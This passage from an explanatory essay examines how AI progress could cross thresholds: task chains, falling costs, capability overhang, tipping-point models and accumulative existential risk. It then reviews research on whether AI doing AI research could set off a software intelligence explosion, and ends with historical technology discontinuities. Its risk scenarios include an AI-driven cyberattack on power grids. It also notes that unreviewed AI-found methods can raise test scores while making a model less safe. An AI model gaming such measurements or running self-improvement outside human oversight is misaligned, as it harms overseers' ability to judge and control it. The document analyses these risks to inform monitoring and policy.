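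Bottlenecks mainly reassure people who worry that the economy will change too quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits yet bring its risks forward. Production requires every link in the chain to work, but someone who wants to do damage only has to break one. Jones's example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and little else. It could not run an economy, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

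### Falling costs

The phishing example showed how a steadily falling price can make an activity profitable within a short time. The same thing can happen when AI competes with paid workers. Adoption jumps if most employers pay about the same for the human alternative, get work of the same quality from the AI, and can switch quickly.

If employers pay people different amounts for the same job, the jump spreads out over time. Suppose some firms pay $10 and others pay $100. At the rate Carlini estimated, AI prices fall tenfold in 18 months, so the firms that pay $100 would be tempted to switch to AI 18 months before the others.

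A jump in adoption also need not cause a jump in output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task when using machines costs the same as using workers, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. So many workers could lose their tasks in a year when productivity barely changed.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* why a firm may hand several steps to AI at once. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person can check just the final output. Adding another step therefore saves a check but raises the chance of failure.

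An invented example shows how this produces a threshold. A report has three steps, and AI gets each one right with the same probability. A worker needs 20 minutes to check either a single step or the finished report, and AI redoes whatever was checked if it is wrong. At 50% accuracy, checking every step takes 120 minutes on average, while checking only the finished report takes 160. At 70% accuracy, the figures are 86 and 58 minutes. The firm saves time by checking only the finished report once accuracy passes about 58%. The worker's time falls smoothly as accuracy passes that point, but supervision changes all at once, because nobody checks the first two steps individually any more.

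Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people give to AI cluster together in workflows far more often than they would by chance. Among similar steps, those whose neighbors went to AI were also more likely to go to AI themselves. A language model supplied the order of tasks in the occupational data, but the clustering also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. This is decent evidence that firms build chains, though it does not show any firm switching. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) similarly concludes from theory that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when the quality of automation improves smoothly.

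Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case against sudden adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. They expect the spread to take decades, because people, organizations and laws change slowly. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

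The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals had started using chatbots on their own, without waiting for their institutions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives some support to each side. Writing took centuries to spread, and the printing press took decades. But anyone can cheaply copy an AI model once its developer releases it, whereas nuclear technology requires rare materials and complex facilities. These comparisons are loose, and a person trying out a chatbot is a much smaller change than a hospital reorganizing itself around one.

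Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that AI won't cause sudden mass unemployment. Their argument applies less well to misuse, because criminal groups don't need regulatory approval or redesigned factories, and they can do harm while most of the economy is still testing AI. Slow adoption can also be uneven. In Demirer and colleagues' model, better AI may change little for a long time, until it can handle longer chains of tasks and firms rearrange their work.

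### Overhang

A model may be able to do more than anyone has yet got it to do, a gap known as an overhang. If someone finds a better way to prompt it, connects it to better tools or lets it use more computing power on each answer, its measured ability can jump without any new training. With chains, bottlenecks and prices, the effects of a model's underlying abilities can change abruptly while the abilities stay on trend, but an overhang can produce a real discontinuity in what people see the model do.

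In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, for example, even DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, could not reliably add up the numbers for more than six words in one turn when it had to answer immediately. Letting such models write out their reasoning first increased the number considerably. DeepSeek-R1, a version built to reason before it answers, managed over 100 words, but its developer had trained it to reason, so not all of that ability was already present in DeepSeek-V3.

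The million-step puzzle is a cleaner case because the researchers changed how they used the models without changing the models. *ExeWorldBench* reports a more everyday case, in which GPT-6 Astra's scores fell least on long tasks when it ran inside Codex CLI, a program that lets a model work on code from the command line.

An overhang can have abrupt effects only if models already have the ability and the method that unlocks it is inexpensive and easy to copy. Many methods work on one kind of task but help little on another. Voting at every step solved the Towers of Hanoi, but Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved results only marginally on their adding task.

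Developers can shrink an overhang by testing each model with the best available methods before release. But they cannot test it with methods nobody has invented yet, so a model that was safe at release may not be safe a year later. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a single test, and a worse one for models people have already downloaded.

### What makes a tipping point

A threshold becomes a tipping point only if the change beyond it sustains itself and is hard to reverse. The simplest mathematical picture of this is the fold:

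dx/dt = c + x − x³

Here x is the state of a system, c is the outside pressure on it, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. For example, x could be how heavily a country relies on AI to run its infrastructure, with negative numbers for light reliance and positive numbers for heavy reliance, and c could be the commercial pressure to rely on it more. The "+ x" term represents feedback, in which the more the country relies on AI, the faster its reliance grows, perhaps because the engineers who could run the infrastructure by hand retire. The "− x³" term eventually stops the growth. Nobody has fitted this equation to data about AI, so it only shows what kind of behavior is possible.

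When c is 0, the country can settle at x = −1 or x = 1, and it returns to the same state after a small disturbance. The point x = 0 is an unstable balance between the two states, like the top of a hill between two valleys. A country pushed past that point moves to the other state.

As c rises slowly, the lower resting state creeps upward and the balance point moves down toward it. When c reaches about 0.385, they meet at x = −0.58 and both disappear. x then climbs to about 1.15, however slowly c was rising. Reducing c to 0.38 does not return x to the lower state, and even reducing it to 0 leaves x at 1. The pressure c would have to reverse direction and pass −0.385 before x fell back to the lower state.

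Chained steps produce a threshold but no tipping point, because if accuracy dropped from 99% to 95%, success on the 50-step task would drop back to 8%. The last bottleneck is also only a threshold, as long as someone still knows how to do the human step. The point at which AI becomes cheaper than a worker is only a threshold too, unless the firm has lost the staff it would need to switch back. Jones and Tonetti assume, rather than show, that no task ever returns from machines to people, though the assumption is plausible over decades.

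Overhang meets half of the definition. It is hard to reverse, because a prompting method cannot be withdrawn once it is widely known, but unlocking an ability does not by itself make it keep growing.

Removing a bottleneck or crossing a price threshold can be a tipping point if the resulting change causes more change of the same kind. If wider adoption funds cheaper models, which are then adopted still more widely, crossing that threshold may start a change that sustains itself. If AI takes over the last human step in AI research, the resulting AI might speed up the research that produces its successor, although whether that feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself is a separate question.

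### Crossing a threshold by chance

Real pressures fluctuate, so a system can cross a tipping point before the average pressure reaches it. Suppose c follows a bell curve with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At any given moment, the chance that c exceeds 0.385 is about 3%. If the average rises to 0.3, which still looks safe, the chance is about 20%. A very short rise above 0.385 might not tip the system, because x takes time to move, but a long one would.

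Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studied random crossings of this kind. In Perrier's model a quantity α, which might be computing power or the intensity of attacks on an AI system, varies at random near a critical level α_c. Below that level the damage, Y, is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a new state and Y can be very large. The main theorem is

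Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where η(y) shrinks toward zero as y grows. In words, the chance of an enormous loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. If this were true of AI, a regulator could limit the chance of the worst disasters by keeping α away from α_c, without having to predict what those disasters would look like.

The theorem requires the strong assumption that the jump becomes infinitely large right at the threshold, and Perrier's own example does not satisfy it. There, the new state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so a bigger loss requires α to go further past α_c, and η(y) grows when the theorem requires it to shrink. A system that had only just crossed the threshold would therefore do little damage. The jump in the fold equation is also finite, from −0.58 to 1.15. Perrier offers no data, so the model is best read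 as a reason to watch how much a dangerous quantity fluctuates as well as its average.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the idea of a critical level to society as a whole. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive view, an extremely capable AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse.

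Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments busy with crises at home fail to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

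The fold equation can show why the same shock might be harmless in one decade and disastrous in another. Suppose a shock raises x by 0.5. If c is 0, x moves from −1 to −0.5, which is still below the balance point at 0, so it returns to −1. If accumulated pressure has raised c to 0.3, x starts at about −0.79 and the balance point is at about −0.34. The same shock moves x past the balance point to about −0.29, and x keeps rising. This happens even though c is still below 0.385, because the pressure has already cut the distance between x's starting value and the balance point by more than half.

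If Kasirzadeh is right, a long-term risk could become a present one even if no AI matches people in every area. The harms in the scenario come mostly from assistants, surveillance systems and trading programs, none of which needs that level of ability.

One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. The reply is that the modern world is far more connected, as shown by how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

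The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. Bodies that each watch one sector would share what they see, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. That would be sensible whether or not the harms ever add up to extinction. But the monitors would need to know what to look for, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical level lies or which signals would show that society was approaching it.

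One possible warning sign in the fold equation is that x recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as c rises toward 0.385. At c = 0.3 it recovers at less than half the speed it does at c = 0, and at 0.385 it stops recovering. Officials might therefore learn something by tracking whether power grids, markets and public trust take longer to recover from each successive minor crisis.

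## Whether AI research by AI could speed itself up

When people talk about self-sustaining change in AI, they most often mean AI research done by AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His forecasts of when such a machine would arrive were much too early, but this argument doesn't depend on a date.

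"Unquestionably" is too strong, because although better machines can do more research, each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy example to show that progress could either slow down or speed up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

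Eth and Davidson call the second outcome a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research, even though the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. They leave out hardware growth because making more chips is slow physical work, while a software improvement can run on the chips a company already owns.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research going into it. A common way to model progress is

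growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed set of computers, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good is like having twice as many researchers. Replacing R with A gives

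growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

(with a different constant k). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without any outside help. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, the results are:

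| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

A λ of 1.2 is unrealistically high, but these times depend only on the gap between λ and β, so λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6 would give the same first row.

In that row the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 years. This is a property of the formula, not a forecast, because the formula assumes that λ and β never change. As Eth and Davidson point out, a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to travel through a chip. At some point improvements must become much harder to find. How much the software improves before then is what matters in practice, and Eth and Davidson suspect it could improve a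 lot. By early 2025 the largest training runs used close to 10^26 calculations, about 100 times their rough estimate for what a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, so software that learned as efficiently as a brain would be a large improvement. The comparison is loose, partly because evolution had already shaped the brain before birth.

Progress can also be fast in a fizzle. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, λ/β is 0.7, but the first doubling takes only a month because there are so many AI researchers. Software then improves about thirtyfold in ten months before progress slows noticeably. (Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in this example, against 23% in the table, because Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work.) A safeguard that takes three years to build would be late in this case too, even though the loop never sustained itself. An explosion also doesn't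 need a discontinuity, since progress in the first row of the table accelerates smoothly throughout.

### Estimates from past research

The ratio λ/β, which Eth and Davidson call r, is enough to determine whether progress will accelerate or slow down. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One study of algorithms of all kinds found a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson call this estimate questionable. The table combines some of the other estimates they report with figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability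 in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |

Other estimates for image recognition are similar. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

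Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI is between 1 and 4. They get there by raising the historical figures, perhaps doubling them to account for improvements made after training, such as better prompting, and doubling them again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Raising the figures is reasonable in both cases, but how much to raise them is a judgment. Without these adjustments, the range for image recognition includes both a fizzle and an explosion. Most of the AI estimates also measure the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of operating one.

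### How strong the loop is now

These estimates assume that AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work.

In their loop, better AI increases research effort, more effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. The strength of each of these three links is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even without growth in computing power or staff.

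Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate two of the links from past data, then calculate how strong the third, from AI's abilities to research productivity, would have to be. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at about 1. They use the rise in scores with computing power to estimate how much better algorithms improve AI's abilities. On these figures, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

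They then compare this with what engineers report. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself at present.

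That reading is sensible, but it could be wrong for two reasons. The first is that an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose, with invented figures, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four. The gain would be about 6% per point at first and about 19% per point at the end, and the later rate is above the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold improvement a year, counting everything from training to later refinements. If that figure replaced the tripling and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported 9%. However, research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI on internal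 coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop has been getting stronger. In their view, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite an Anthropic test that compared models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

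Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that process nearly free would at most halve the total cost, so progress would speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. For the same reason, AI could become very good at improving algorithms while its usefulness to the rest of the economy grew much more slowly.

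### Why both capability and efficiency must improve

Most models of the loop treat a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, finds this implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for progress that is too slow in the other.

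If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, there are too few AI researchers. Suppose a company's computers can run 1,000 of them. New abilities let them take over more of the work, but without efficiency gains there are still only 1,000, and they must cover more tasks while ideas get harder to find.

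Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values must exceed 1. Tadepalli calculates an r of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its estimated growth rate of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year (both in logarithms).

Nobody outside the laboratories has a full list of AI research tasks, so estimating capability takes more steps. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work each improvement automates. On the baseline estimate, every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1.

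This makes efficiency the more likely obstacle. But the capability figure assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Some short tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, may be automated later than many long ones. The estimate is also based on 96 test tasks from METR, and the work inside an AI company may have a different mix of lengths.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only the return to efficiency fell short in 37%, only the return to capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the chance of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research.

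The rate of efficiency progress is the input that matters most. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Estimates of this rate vary widely. Prices for running openly available models suggest that efficiency has improved more than threefold a year, while a study that counted only gains that don't depend on more computing power implies about 9% a year.

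In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency is so close to the threshold that a policy reducing the return on efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion. A 6% error in the data would also reverse the result.

Tadepalli seems more worried than Cunningham and colleagues because they are answering different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is with today's division of labor between people and AI. Tadepalli asks how strong it would become if recent trends continued until AI did nearly all the research. The loop could easily be too weak now but strong enough later, as one would expect before a tipping point.

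### Computing power, experiments and checking

The most serious objection is that research also requires testing ideas, which in AI takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional computing power, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out this bottleneck, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

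Eth and Davidson reply that with more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. They add that better researchers would waste fewer experiments, by catching bugs beforehand and stopping a run once the answer was clear, and that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

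They acknowledge a limit to the last reply. If the best models keep getting larger or more capable, experiments on small, old-fashioned models may reveal little about them, and useful experiments could become more expensive again. The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can replace computing power with thought. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, which would be a much better test but an expensive one.

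Another version of the objection concerns the algorithms themselves. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help mainly at large scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and improvements that help at any scale contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6. If future discoveries are similar, AI systems doing research could find better algorithms that nobody has enough hardware to use. Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible reply. Companies were buying more computers every year, so their researchers had reason to look for ideas that work well on more computers. With hardware fixed, they might look for different ideas, though nobody knows whether they would find them.

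Time may also be a bottleneck. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and when it makes research more productive. If training a new system takes three months, an idea that depends on that system can't speed up research for at least three months, however quickly AI came up with it. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training as well, so the delay would probably slow an explosion without ruling it out.

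*Humanity in the Age of AI*, written in late 2025, argues that diminishing returns have already ruled out AI research that speeds itself up. It reports that yearly spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The paper takes these figures as evidence that progress comes from people committing ever more resources, not from AI.

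MMLU is a poor choice for this purpose because scores are capped at 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. Rising costs also don't distinguish a fizzle from an explosion, since the number of papers per doubling rises in both in Eth and Davidson's toy example. The paper had a stronger argument in its claim that people had conceived every major new design of 2023 to 2025. That is still a reason to doubt that an explosion is under way, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research.

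Checking the results might turn out to be the last part of research left to humans. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a short description of a research area and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

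This bottleneck may slow AI research less than it slows most other fields, because a company can test many new methods by running them and measuring whether the model improves. This works only if the measurement captures what the company wants. An unreviewed method could raise test scores while making a model less safe.

### Figures from inside the laboratories

Outsiders cannot measure much of this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, although that spending feeds directly into the feedback loop. Most of what is known comes from the companies, which choose what to measure and what to publish.

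Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and used its own models to rate how far AI has automated each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli could not use the results to estimate capability because Anthropic published only totals, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings.

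The increase is large, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it leads and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

In the same month, OpenAI said in its post *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system adds research effort to the loop, but people still direct it and set the research priorities. Setting priorities may be one of the last steps that AI takes over.

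Other measures of productivity vary widely. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. The eightfold figure is probably the most inflated, since AI makes it easy to write more code than a task needs. Self-estimates are also unreliable. None of these figures measures how much faster a company discovers better algorithms, which is what the condition requires.

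*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, calls the automation of AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains in capability. It suggests that governments should revise any plans based on slow progress if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. It also notes that companies may not want to share how much of their research is automated, because competitors could learn from the figures and regulators could act on them.

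Even with full access, the start of an explosion might be hard to see. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the first three doublings would take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. Current estimates of how fast AI software improves differ from each other by far more than these doubling times do. A company could therefore be almost three years into a self-sustaining acceleration before its own data clearly showed it.

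## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

A jump ought to be easier to see than a slow acceleration, and there are many technologies in which to look for one. The most thorough search is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which updated it until 2020. If large jumps were common in other technologies, people would have some reason to expect one in AI, but if they were very rare, anyone who predicted one would need a special argument.

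### Turning a jump into years

The researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good ones and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They collected about ninety suggestions, kept those they could find data for, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. These included building heights, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs.

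AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures how many years ahead of its trend a technology has jumped. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years early. AI Impacts counted anything more than 10 years early as a discontinuity, and called it large if it was at least 100 years early.

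The old rate of progress is partly a matter of judgment. The researchers assumed that a trend was a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and this choice can greatly change how far ahead of its trend a technology appears. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been rising along a steeper curve, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

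Across the 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than 10 years, and 39 of them exceeded 100 years. Many were in sparse or noisy data, where a new point will often miss the expected line. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump was a clear break from an established trend, in which case the group calls it "robust". Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and they came from these ten events:

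| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
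| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Paris Gun | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The Great Eastern's place on this list is debatable, given how much its jump depends on the choice of curve.

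### What the large jumps had in common

No single cause explains all ten. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines each one, and in several cases steady progress on one measure had to pass a threshold before it counted on another. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes needed a range of about 1,600 miles before their speed counted toward the record for crossing the Atlantic, and they kept getting faster while their range grew. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner.

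The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it had to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that anyone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this jump. A jump on one measure can therefore be foreseen years ahead by tracking another.

Other jumps happened because somebody wanted something extreme. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts could find was about 1 mile. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, so it may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The steamship Great Eastern was a similar jump in ship size, and it never filled its cargo holds.

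Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. These 16 trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the rest. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in measures they care a great deal about, and usually find many small ones.

In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the ceramic superconductor of 1987. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, it is the most important finding for preparation, because people who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards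 rather than a return to the old pace.

### The atomic bomb and penicillin

Engineers can rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2, or two doublings. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons rated about 4,500, a jump of another eleven doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts them about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Drawing the earlier trend differently still gives more than 3,000 years, so the evidence for this jump is much stronger than for the Great Eastern's.

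People often attribute the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material to sustain itself. AI Impacts thinks the main cause was that atomic nuclei store far more energy than chemical bonds do.

Early atomic bombs brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with development costs spread over the first nine bombs. These figures are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. But someone who tracked only explosive power per dollar might have seen nothing unusual in 1945, when a single plane became able to destroy a city. Most experts would not have warned them either, because a few years earlier even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible.

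Penicillin, by contrast, was a famous breakthrough that did not produce a jump on the measures AI Impacts could check. American companies began mass production between 1942 and 1944, and doctors soon preferred penicillin to every other treatment for syphilis. Reported syphilis cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest single change equaled only four years of earlier progress. The largest change in deaths equaled five years of earlier progress, and it came around 1940, before the United States had enough penicillin to treat even ten people.

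Among syphilis patients who finished their treatment, penicillin does not seem to have cured a higher share than the older combination of arsenic and bismuth, which cured more than 90%. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients got a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it. That seems like a jump in convenience, although treatment had already been improving fast. The arsenic drugs had replaced mercury, which took years and killed many patients.

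There is less evidence on penicillin than on the bomb. The figures for cases begin only in 1941, and nobody has a good data series on how unpleasant treatment was. Still, a drug can change medicine within a few years without being ten years ahead of a trend.

### What the base rate can show

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained a large, robust jump. The researchers were looking for jumps when they chose the trends, so 32% isn't the chance that any given technology will jump. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. It also found that a trend had such a jump only about once in a thousand years on average, though some trends go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800.

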